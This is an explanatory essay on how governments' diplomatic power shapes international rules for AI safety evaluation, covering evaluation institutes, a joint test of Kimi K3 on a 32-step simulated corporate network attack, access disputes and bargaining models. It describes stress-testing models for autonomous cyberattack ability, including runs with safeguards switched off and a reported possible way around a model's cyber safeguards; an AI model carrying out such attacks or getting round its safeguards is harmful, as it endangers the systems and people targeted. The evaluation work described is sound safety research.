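# How governments' diplomatic power shapes international rules for AI safety evaluation

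## AI evaluation institutes and the idea of an international regime

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what harm it could do or enable, and how well its safeguards hold. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The companies that build these models test them, and since 2023 several governments have also set up evaluation institutes, public bodies that test advanced models or develop methods for testing them. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). They are trying to agree on how to test, who gets access to the models and whose results count. No treaty settles these questions, so the answers depend on what governments can persuade or press one another to accept. Their power to do this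 is far from equal, since most of the strongest models come from companies in one member country, the United States.

### One test, from design to report

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI is part of the US standards agency NIST. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by 27 July. After that, anyone with enough hardware could run a copy and nobody could recall it. CAISI (2026) published the joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

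The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance its members wrote together, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing, then define exactly which capability they want to measure, then justify the claim that the chosen test measures it. AISI had worked through this problem for cyberattacks. Its older tests were "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model must break into one system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) explained that such puzzles measure single skills, whereas a real intruder has to chain dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours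 to complete it. AISI scores a model by the number of steps it completes.

The next element is the protocol, which sets the number of attempts, the computing power and the test conditions. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, on the same network, performance was still improving as the token count neared 100 million, and AISI expected more improvement beyond it. Two institutes with different token limits would therefore report different scores for the same model.

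The protocol also has to deal with capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The two institutes therefore ran versions of the American closed-weight models, whose weights the companies keep private, with the safeguards switched off. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is a fair measure of capability, but it is misleading about what the public can obtain, because the American models on general sale have their safeguards on.

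Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese model with public weights, and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models the institutes had tested completed it in six and seven of ten. This shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to establish how often it would succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from below 1 per cent to roughly 45 per cent.

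A second test supported the same conclusion. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

When testers write the report, they have to make a claim that their results support. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could, on its own, attack small and weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. They added that the simulation had no active defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms, and contained an attack path its designers had built in. They called the assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a selection of tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*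 (2026) is a fuller report, with 21 pages covering general capabilities, cyber capabilities and safeguards. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, another Anthropic model. Yet on The Last Ones alone, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in AISI's April results. Officials who saw only one of these comparisons would rank the models differently depending on which one they saw, even though both comparisons come from sound government science.

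### What a tester needs

Evaluators first need access to the model. They may only be able to send questions and read answers, may also receive technical information and versions without safeguards, or may be able to examine the weights. Each higher level of access requires more cooperation from the developer and may also require the consent of the developer's government. A request from the US government was enough to block Britain's AISI, one of the world's most experienced institutes, from reviewing a new model. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* carried a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, and had now dropped the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Anthropic had meanwhile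 stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1.

Evaluators also need computing power. Ten attempts at up to 100 million tokens each can use a billion tokens for one model on one test. Staff are harder to get. Someone with attack experience has to build the simulated network, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out whether a low score reflects a weak model or a broken test. Where another AI model does the grading, the Network advises checking a sample of its marks against human judgement. Smaller institutes cannot do all of this for every release. The French institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators first work out which decision the test will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if they find something.

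Testers also need arrangements for secrecy, because publishing their methods lets others check the results but can also spoil the test or cause harm. A model that has seen the questions in training will score higher than it should, and a published method for drawing out knowledge of biological weapons is itself dangerous. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, contains the Canadian institute's advice to publish enough for others to understand and trust a result. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), in its account of the same piece, adds the limit of "selective disclosure", which means stating the purpose and method but withholding sensitive data and ways around the safeguards. This is sensible for a single evaluator, but between governments it means that a foreign institute is least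 able to repeat the most important results, and must either accept them on trust or disregard them.

### Institutes and regulators

Evaluation institutes such as AISI and CAISI produce evidence and methods. They lack a regulator's power to decide what companies may do and to penalise those that disobey, so neither can order a developer to hand over a model, forbid a release or impose a fine. When governments met in Seoul in May 2024, they described the institutes' work as research, testing and guidance, and the accompanying Seoul Declaration named "supervisory bodies" as another type of institution.

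The European Union does not fit this division. Its AI Office has a safety unit and also supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The code of practice that accompanies the Act requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The United States had nothing comparable at federal level. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, found no federal law or regulation that applied to large language models as of October 2025. A year later, President Trump's new AI task force told developers that they must report security incidents, but it did not require them to test their models. The same test result can therefore affect a company's legal position in the EU while serving only as advice in the United States.

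### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 governments and the EU signed a declaration and the UK government launched what it describes as the world's first AI safety institute. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the United States, Japan and Singapore founded their own institutes within months. In April 2024, the EU and the United States agreed that the EU's AI Office and the American institute would develop evaluation tools together.

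At the next summit, in Seoul, governments turned these separate ties into a plan for a group. On 21 May 2024 ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The signatories were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They expressed a "shared ambition" to develop a network and said they intended to make their technical methods interoperable, so that the methods would work together and others could use the results. The steps they listed "may include" sharing information about models "as appropriate", and they committed to no deadlines.

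The group held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but did not take seats separate from the EU's, while Kenya took a seat without having signed. The group took its present name in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. It has since run joint tests, and it had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026. China, where Kimi K3 was developed, signed at Bletchley but has never been a member.

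### How much of a regime exists

*Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), by the political scientist Stephen Krasner, gives the standard definition of an international regime. A regime consists of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actor expectations converge" on some issue. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific actions, and procedures are the ways the parties make and carry out collective choices. A regime in this sense can exist without a treaty.

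Principles are the most developed part of an international regime for AI evaluation. The governments at Seoul affirmed that policy needs reliable and reproducible evidence about AI safety, and that safety is part of responsible innovation.

The members have also agreed on professional norms. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of consensus that they listed after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Evaluators should state their objectives in advance, report uncertainty, make their work repeatable in principle, and consider how a model behaves in different languages. These are obligations to the readers of an evaluator's report. They do not give any government the right to examine a model or require any government to share its findings.

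The only shared rules are a modest set, the Network's guidance of July 2026. It covers existing automated tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a human user, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model acts over many steps with tools, though the Network noted that much of the advice carries over. The Last Ones is an agentic evaluation, so the two governments that jointly tested Kimi K3 were working beyond what the ten members had agreed in writing. AISI says that agentic capabilities are the next topic.

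The Network has almost no decision-making procedures. It has a coordinator and regular meetings, but neither the Seoul Statement nor the guidance contains a voting rule, a way to settle a disputed result, or a means of checking what members do. In October 2026, about 400 scientists called for an international body to oversee containment standards for models with strong cyber capabilities and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. Their proposal would fill part of this gap, which the Network was not designed to do.

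The evidence supports little more than calling this "a regime in the making." Krasner treats principles and norms as the defining parts of a regime, and rules and procedures as things that can change while the regime stays the same. By that standard, one is forming. But he also requires members to sometimes give up a short-term interest because they expect others to do the same later, and the Network's members have not visibly had to do so. Its guidance is voluntary, and it had no rule on access to models, so Washington broke none when it asked companies to keep models from AISI.

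Susan Strange, whose objection Krasner reports, would have called even that too generous. She argued that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts, so scholars should study power and interests directly. Most of the scholars in Krasner's volume took a middle view: regimes can matter, but only where states acting separately all end up worse off than they need to be, not where each state simply wants to beat the others. AI evaluation involves both situations. Ten institutes that each build their own simulated networks waste money and get results they cannot compare. But a test of Kimi K3 also measures a rival's technology, and the state running it plainly wants to stay ahead.

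### Diplomatic power and its three effects

Diplomatic power is a government's ability to change what other governments agree to, through offers, threats, expertise or convening. Krasner distinguishes power that serves the common good from power that serves particular interests. In practice, officials claim to do both at once. In a February note on the Network, CAISI (2026) promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" and, in the same sentence, for the best measurement science. British ministers speak of an "honest broker" while seeking a leading role. Asking what the power changes is more useful than asking whose interests it serves. There are three possible answers, and each needs different evidence.

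Diplomatic power can change whether governments reach an agreement at all. One measure of agreement is how many parties join and which ones. The other is how deeply they commit, on a scale from a statement of intent, through shared guidance, to a binding duty to test or to accept another country's results. An agreement with fewer members can have a deeper commitment. Twenty-nine parties signed at Bletchley, while eleven signed the more specific text at Seoul, which went a little further but was still close to the bottom of the scale.

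Diplomatic power can change whose terms the agreement contains. The evidence is whose drafts end up in the common text and whose tests the other institutes then run. The Network's members built their guidance most notably on NIST AI 800-2, an American document. CAISI has said that the consensus in San Diego reflected much of its own work, and although it has an interest in saying so, the guidance supports the claim. Influence also ran the other way, since the joint test of Kimi K3 used a simulated network of British design. In both cases, the influence seems to have come more from expertise than from pressure. A government that brings a usable draft or a working test saves the others work, and they adopt its choices about what to measure. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued the guidance to its own public within the month, in *Best practice for automated evaluation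 of large language models* (2026), but publication is a weaker sign of use than test reports that follow the guidance would be.

Diplomatic power can also affect whether members keep an agreement when that requires them to give something up. Compliance measures this by comparing a government's actions with its commitments. Krasner treats a growing mismatch between the two as a sign that a regime is weakening. But compliance means little if the agreement lacks depth. In the Seoul Statement, the steps "may include" sharing information "as appropriate", so a government can hardly violate it. Even a perfect record of compliance would therefore be no evidence that diplomatic power had made governments keep their commitments.

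For each effect, it is unclear what the others would have done anyway. The October reversal over British access came after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC, but the American administration was already moving towards stricter oversight of its own developers. British diplomacy may have changed the decision or only affected when it was made.

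## Deciding what the agreement should cover

Before a government can press others to sign an agreement, it has to decide what the agreement should require. Proposals for AI evaluation have roughly four aims, from least to most demanding: common test methods, shared access to models and findings, acceptance of one another's results, and verified limits on untested models. A government that asks for too little gets another statement of intent, but it may get nothing if it asks for too much, because each further step requires its partners to give up something they care about more.

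### Four possible aims

Governments that want common methods have to agree on how to build a test, which protocol to run it under and how to report the result, and each has to give up some of its own methods. An institute that has spent two years on a simulated network may have to run someone else's, and its new scores will not be comparable with its old ones. Most countries would give up little, because they have few methods of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 23 provisions that create safety institutes, toolkits and similar bodies or programmes without requiring an evaluation from anyone. Human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appeared only twice in the sample, in the EU's code of practice and in a British document of 2024. The few governments with working tests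 would therefore give up the most, and they are also the most likely to insist on their own methods.

This aim is met when two institutes test the same model separately and their scores differ by no more than their stated uncertainty. That is hard to achieve today. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, warned that the results of evaluating an AI system's values can vary widely with simple details of the experiment. Formal standards bodies may be too slow to help. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models with public weights, makes this criticism of certification through ISO, the international standards organisation, and looks to cooperation between the institutes instead.

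Shared access requires greater concessions, which differ from country to country. A country whose companies build frontier models gives up some control over who sees them before release, and risks a foreign institute leaking trade secrets or model weights. A country without such companies has to keep others' secrets, and may have to share findings that its own intelligence services would rather keep to themselves, such as a previously unknown flaw that a model has found in widely used software.

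The *Singapore Consensus* describes "areas of mutual interest", where developers gain by sharing research even with competitors, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. It includes some risk evaluations in these areas. Sharing a way of measuring risk fits that description better than sharing an unreleased model. For the models, the document calls for secure infrastructure that would allow thorough testing while preventing theft.

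A signed access clause would prove little about whether a foreign institute will get access when relations between the two governments are bad. Better evidence is that the institute receives a new model during such a period, with the agreed level of access and early enough to test it before release. The arrangement between Washington and London did not meet this standard in 2026, when the US administration asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

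A government that accepts another country's results gives up the final say. Its regulator relies on a test that its own staff did not run, and its ministers take the blame at home if the test missed something. Acceptance also matters only if the result can affect a decision. In the mapping of twenty jurisdictions, thirty provisions require a national authority to carry out evaluations, and a foreign result could in principle satisfy some of them. Singapore's framework also proposes a baseline set of required safety tests and eventually an accreditation scheme, while bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. National rules go out of date at different speeds, so *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes both mutual recognition of rules and regular reviews of safety standards. The evidence that an agreement works is that a regulator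 no longer demands a repeat test it would once have required. This evidence is most convincing when the foreign result was unwelcome, for instance because it delayed a domestic company's product.

Under verified limits, governments promise that nobody in their territory will train or release a model beyond an agreed level of capability until someone has tested it. They give up the freedom to move first, and they let foreign inspectors check data centres, chip purchases or training records. The limits work if those inspectors can tell whether a large untested model exists in time for other governments to respond.

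No such agreement exists, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a route to one that starts from existing institutions. The institutes would run their first tests and build up the Network, AI summits would work out safeguards, and an International AI Agency would then monitor compliance and try out data centre inspections. Countries that joined would keep their access to advanced chips. Belfield expects the early structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards, though the nuclear regime that serves as the model took decades to build.

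Interest in verification extends beyond the Network's members. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, ranks comparable evaluations as the first priority for cooperation and checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments as the second. The report does not represent any government's position. It also assesses the readiness of 24 countries and finds most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation or verification. Many governments could therefore agree to verified limits well before they could check whether others were complying.

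### The coordination problem

Two bargaining problems make these aims hard to reach, and they need different remedies. In the first, a coordination problem, every government prefers one standard to several, but they disagree on which one. Game theorists call this situation Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart but prefer different events. Once governments agree on a standard, none of them gains by leaving it, so it needs little policing.

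In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner studied problems of this kind in broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing other countries from satellites). He argued that states in these areas had mostly been fighting over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no state can gain unless another loses. Institutional design cannot settle such a choice, and he found that bargaining power usually did. Much of the scholarship on international regimes at the time instead explained cooperation as a cure for market failure, in which states miss a gain that all of them could have with better information and monitoring.

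His cases differ in how equal the states were and in what they disagreed about. In radio spectrum allocation before the 1970s and telecommunications before the 1980s, states mainly wanted to avoid an outcome that all of them disliked, and they agreed with little conflict. New technologies then changed their power and interests, and they began to fight over who got what. In broadcasting and remote sensing, power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles. They formed no regime, and the strong states did as they pleased.

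AI testing has something in common with both groups. A common protocol would give the institutes the comparable results they want, and the government that wrote the first draft avoids having to change its own methods. But governments have less reason to agree than they did on radio, because different token limits only make the institutes' results hard to compare, whereas two transmitters on the same frequency ruin each other's signals. A government also needs no permission to test a model with public weights, just as a state with a satellite needs none to photograph its neighbours. If Krasner's cases are a guide, strong states in that position will be tempted to act alone.

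### The racing problem

In a racing problem, each government gains by skipping tests while others test, because testing takes time and a rival that releases untested models in the meantime may take the lead. But if every government skips testing, all are in more danger than if all had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a common standard does not solve it, because a government that has signed still gains by cheating. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory, makes the same distinction in AI policy, treating capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and standard-setting as a coordination problem.

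*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes the motive as a formula:

U = m(own) − ψ × m(rival)

Here U is a country's security, m is AI capability, and ψ (psi) is a positive number measuring how much the rivalry matters. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure while its rival continues. Both countries therefore cut safety work to the minimum they can tolerate, which is less than would be best for the world.

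Whether governments face a dilemma depends on how dangerous they think the race is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which each player chooses safe or unsafe development in each round. If one player is unsafe and the other is safe, the unsafe player gets 2.4 points and the safe one gets 0.6. Two unsafe players get 2 each, and two safe players get 1 each. These payoffs create no dilemma, because both players do better by being unsafe.

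The risk of disaster, which builds up over the whole game, changes that. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping a disaster that would cost them everything. The two strategies break even when the risk of disaster is about 13 per cent (9 divided by 68). Two governments that believed the risk was lower would rather race, and would have no use for a treaty. These numbers come from a laboratory game, but real governments make the same kind of comparison with worse information. Test results are among the few things that could change their estimate of the danger, so work on common testing methods may affect whether anyone later wants limits.

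Where the dilemma is real, states need to monitor each other's compliance, because they can only reward cooperation and punish cheating if they can tell one from the other. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, discussed this ability as part of how repeated dealings help states to cooperate. Monitoring also reduces what a state can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that agreements with built-in verification would probably be more stable, because they make it harder for a cheater to build up a large lead.

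Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how the cost of monitoring limits a deal in which two countries pause frontier AI development and either could secretly resume. The pause can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. That cost rises over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater needs fewer months to reach the frontier and the other side has less time to react. In the worked example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. The cost of monitoring exceeds the gains from cooperation after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

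Deterrence is hardest between close rivals. If the country behind has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan presents the inputs as illustrative, so month 18.9 is not a reliable date to plan around. The trend is more useful to a negotiator, because it implies that a limit partners can afford to check this year may be too expensive to check in two years.

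*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation involves bargaining over which deal to sign and then enforcing it, so treating common methods as a coordination problem and verified limits as a racing problem misdescribes what leaders face. Governments could write a limit on untested models in dozens of ways, with different thresholds, tests and inspectors, and they would rank the versions differently. Shared access already has an enforcement problem, since a government can use its partners' findings while holding back its own models.

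Fearon also found that the two stages conflict. Governments that expect to deal with one another for a long time have more reason to keep their word, because cheating now would lose them cooperation later. But they also bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms. A durable agreement may therefore take longer to reach than a weak one. The Network's guidance was perhaps easy to agree on partly because nobody expected to be held to it.

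### A worked example of bargaining

A small example with invented numbers shows how power affects bargaining. Suppose a common protocol is worth 5 units in total to two countries, in saved work and comparable results. Country A, which has large AI companies and a strong institute, gets 1.5 units if it works alone, and Country B gets 0.5. Neither country will accept less than this amount, called its outside option. The two countries get 2 units in total if they work separately, so an agreement creates a gain of 3. If they split the gain equally, each adds 1.5 to its outside option, and A ends up with 3 and B with 2.

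If V is the total and a and b are A's and B's outside options, A receives a + (V − a − b)/2 and B receives b + (V − a − b)/2. When the two sides can transfer units freely to each other, this is also the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining problems in 1950.

If A's outside option rises to 3, perhaps because its institute has become good enough to need little help, the gain from agreeing shrinks to 1.5. A then gets 3.75 and B gets 1.25. The table continues this calculation.

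| A's outside option | Total gain from agreeing | A receives | B receives | What A gains by signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Above 4.5 | none | no agreement | no agreement | none |

As A grows stronger, it gets a larger share but gains less by signing. When its outside option reaches 4.5, it gains nothing. Above that, the two countries' outside options add up to more than the 5 available, so no split can satisfy both.

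Country B can respond by improving its own outside option. If A's stands at 3 and B raises its own from 0.5 to 1.5, the split moves to 3.25 and 1.75. But this also shrinks the gain from agreeing, and two countries that can both manage alone may never sign. B can also use issue linkage, which makes agreement on one matter depend on another. Suppose A's outside option has reached 5 while B's is still 0.5, so no agreement is possible. If B adds something worth 1 unit to the package, such as a trade concession, the total rises to 6 and an agreement is possible again, with 5.25 for A and 0.75 for B.

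Among other simplifications, the model assumes that each side knows the other's outside option. Real governments do not, and Fearon points out that this lets them bluff about the least they would accept. If A pretends that its outside option is 3 when it is really 1.5, it may win the better split, or it may hold out so long that both sides lose a deal they wanted.

The model also assumes that the countries can divide the 5 units like money. But a protocol sets a single token limit, and a government that dislikes it needs compensation in some other form, such as computing time or the right to draft the next test. The split also need not be equal, since a government with an election coming may accept less to finish sooner. And because the model includes only two governments, it leaves out the possibility that, in a group of ten, some could sign without the others.

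Two further assumptions limit the model to friendly countries. The first is that both sides keep the deal, so the model describes coordination and does not cover cheating. The second is that each side cares only about its own share. Rivals also want the other side to get less, so they may gain nothing from a protocol that two allies would sign. Under the rivalry formula with ψ set at 1, A values its own units minus B's. In the original split, A is then 1 unit ahead both without a deal (1.5 against 0.5) and with one (3 against 2), so it gains nothing by signing. With ψ at 0.5, the deal is worth 2 to A, compared with 1.25 without it, so A signs.

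### What governments can get accepted at home

So far we have treated each country as a single actor. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described negotiation as a game that leaders play at two tables at once. They face foreign governments at one table and legislators, agencies and interest groups from their own country at the other. A deal counts only if it also has enough support at home. Putnam called the set of all deals that would have this support a country's win-set. Agreement is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

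A small win-set, meaning that few possible agreements would be approved at home, makes agreement less likely, but it can also improve a negotiator's terms. If the other side can see that the negotiator cannot concede more, it has to concede or leave without a deal. In talks over the Panama Canal, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

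In the invented example, suppose the outside options are back at 1.5 and 0.5 and A's legislature will reject anything that gives A less than 3.5. That rules out the equal split of 3 and 2. B still has reason to accept 1.5, since its outside option is 0.5, and A gets half a unit more than it would have without the legislature's demand. If the legislature insisted on more than 4.5, there would be no deal.

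Putnam linked the size of the win-set to what people at home lose if there is no agreement. If they would lose little, they will accept fewer deals. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries (his example was the United States) to make fewer international agreements and to drive harder bargains in those they did make. His account matches the arithmetic of outside options, but adds that the relevant loss is that of whoever can block the deal, which may differ from the loss to the country as a whole.

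Disagreement at home can also make a deal possible. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980. In each country, a faction inside the government already wanted the policy but had been losing the argument until foreign pressure helped it win. Putnam concluded that the governments would very probably not have made the same changes on their own, at least not on that scale or so soon, and that outside pressure would have failed without those allies at home. A government that wants a partner to share test findings would benefit from knowing which of the partner's agencies already favour sharing them.

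The Bonn summit is also some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the racing problem. Germany and Japan kept their promises more than six months before Carter acted on his. He could have kept the benefits and dropped his oil pledge, but almost nobody in his administration treated the pledge as irrelevant, because breaking it would have caused serious political and diplomatic damage.

The worry at Bonn had been whether Carter could keep his promise. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a negotiator signs in good faith but then cannot get the deal accepted or carried out at home. Monitoring will reveal such a failure, but the threat of punishment may not prevent it, since the negotiator already wanted to comply.

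Agreements on AI evaluation can fail at home even though most are informal and need no vote in a legislature. Putnam used "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that a deal needs in order to work, and gave the example of trade unions refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated. AI developers can also withhold the cooperation a deal needs. Where no law obliges a company to submit an unreleased model for testing, a government cannot guarantee its partners access to that model. The partners have good reason to ask whether the company has agreed before they offer anything in return.

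## Assessing a government's leverage

Five things can give a government leverage in talks on AI evaluation: legal authority over developers, control of chips and cloud computing, a large market, skill at testing, and the standing to bring other governments together. The United States dominates in legal authority and in control of chips and cloud computing. Britain relies almost entirely on its testing skill and its standing with other governments. In 2026, these American and British strengths came into conflict over access to new models.

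### Legal authority over developers

A government can order a company on its own territory to do things that a foreign government can only request. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export-control powers, which usually govern sales of sensitive goods and technology. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* reports that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic said the government was concerned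 about a possible way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and that it had received no detailed written evidence of one.

A government that can do this can often get companies to cooperate just by asking. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. In June OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 while the US government sought early access, though it objected to making such a process permanent, according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6 as US seeks early access*. Companies call these arrangements voluntary, and no statute requires them, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its foreign customers overnight has good reason to agree.

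China has a clearer legal basis for testing before release. Its 2023 interim measures require a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms if the service could sway public opinion. The assessment serves political control as well as safety, so a foreign institute could not simply adopt the results.

Legal authority works best for withholding access. Washington can keep an American model from a British tester, but that does not oblige Britain to accept an American test result. Withholding a model also damages relations with governments whose agreement Washington might later want. After the June order, the European Commission warned that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии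 в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. No government can withhold a model whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3.

### Chips and cloud computing

Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and only a few countries make the chips or the machines that produce them. A government that controls part of this supply can block sales or attach conditions to them. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Cloud computing allows finer control, because a provider can cut off a customer in hours, whereas a buyer keeps a chip once it is delivered. Five American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, according to a Reuters report in ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

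In principle, Washington could supply chips only to countries that accept a common test, much as Belfield proposed for members of his agency. It came closest with a January 2025 rule that capped chip sales to most countries and set security conditions for large data centres abroad. Those conditions concerned theft and diversion, not safety testing, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

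The government that controls the supply usually has companies that want to sell, so every sale it blocks costs its own industry money and gives the buyer a reason to find another supplier. Chip controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but they did not stop Moonshot from building a model that could complete AISI's simulated attack. They also do little to control testing, since running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it.

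### A large market with entry conditions

The European Union hosts few frontier developers, but developers elsewhere want to sell to its several hundred million customers, so it can set conditions on those sales. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, although none of them has its headquarters in the EU. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing was optional, but a company that declined still had to show by other means that it complied with the AI Act.

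Despite its large market, the EU has not gained early access to the strongest models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, and it still had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain, with a much smaller market, had published its test of the first Mythos model in April. The EU's conditions for market entry apply when a company wants to sell there, so a company that holds a model back from Europe, or offers it to a few approved customers elsewhere, has less reason to give the EU access quickly.

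### How Britain got access through testing skill

Britain has no law that lets AISI demand a model for testing. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American, and so are OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he intended to make the voluntary testing agreements compulsory, as Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* noted, but they were still voluntary in October 2026.

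AISI could offer companies useful work. Companies can hire people who know how to attack software, but they have less access to what governments know about weapons and hostile states. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that collaborating with the two institutes led to stronger safeguards against biological misuse and faster repair of security flaws. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had not known about. A company that lets in such testers gets expert criticism before release and can tell customers and regulators that a government has examined its product.

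The published evaluations made AISI more valuable to other governments and to AI developers. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. After AISI published that result in April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute. Each new test gave AISI experience that few other governments had, which gave the next developer a reason to work with it.

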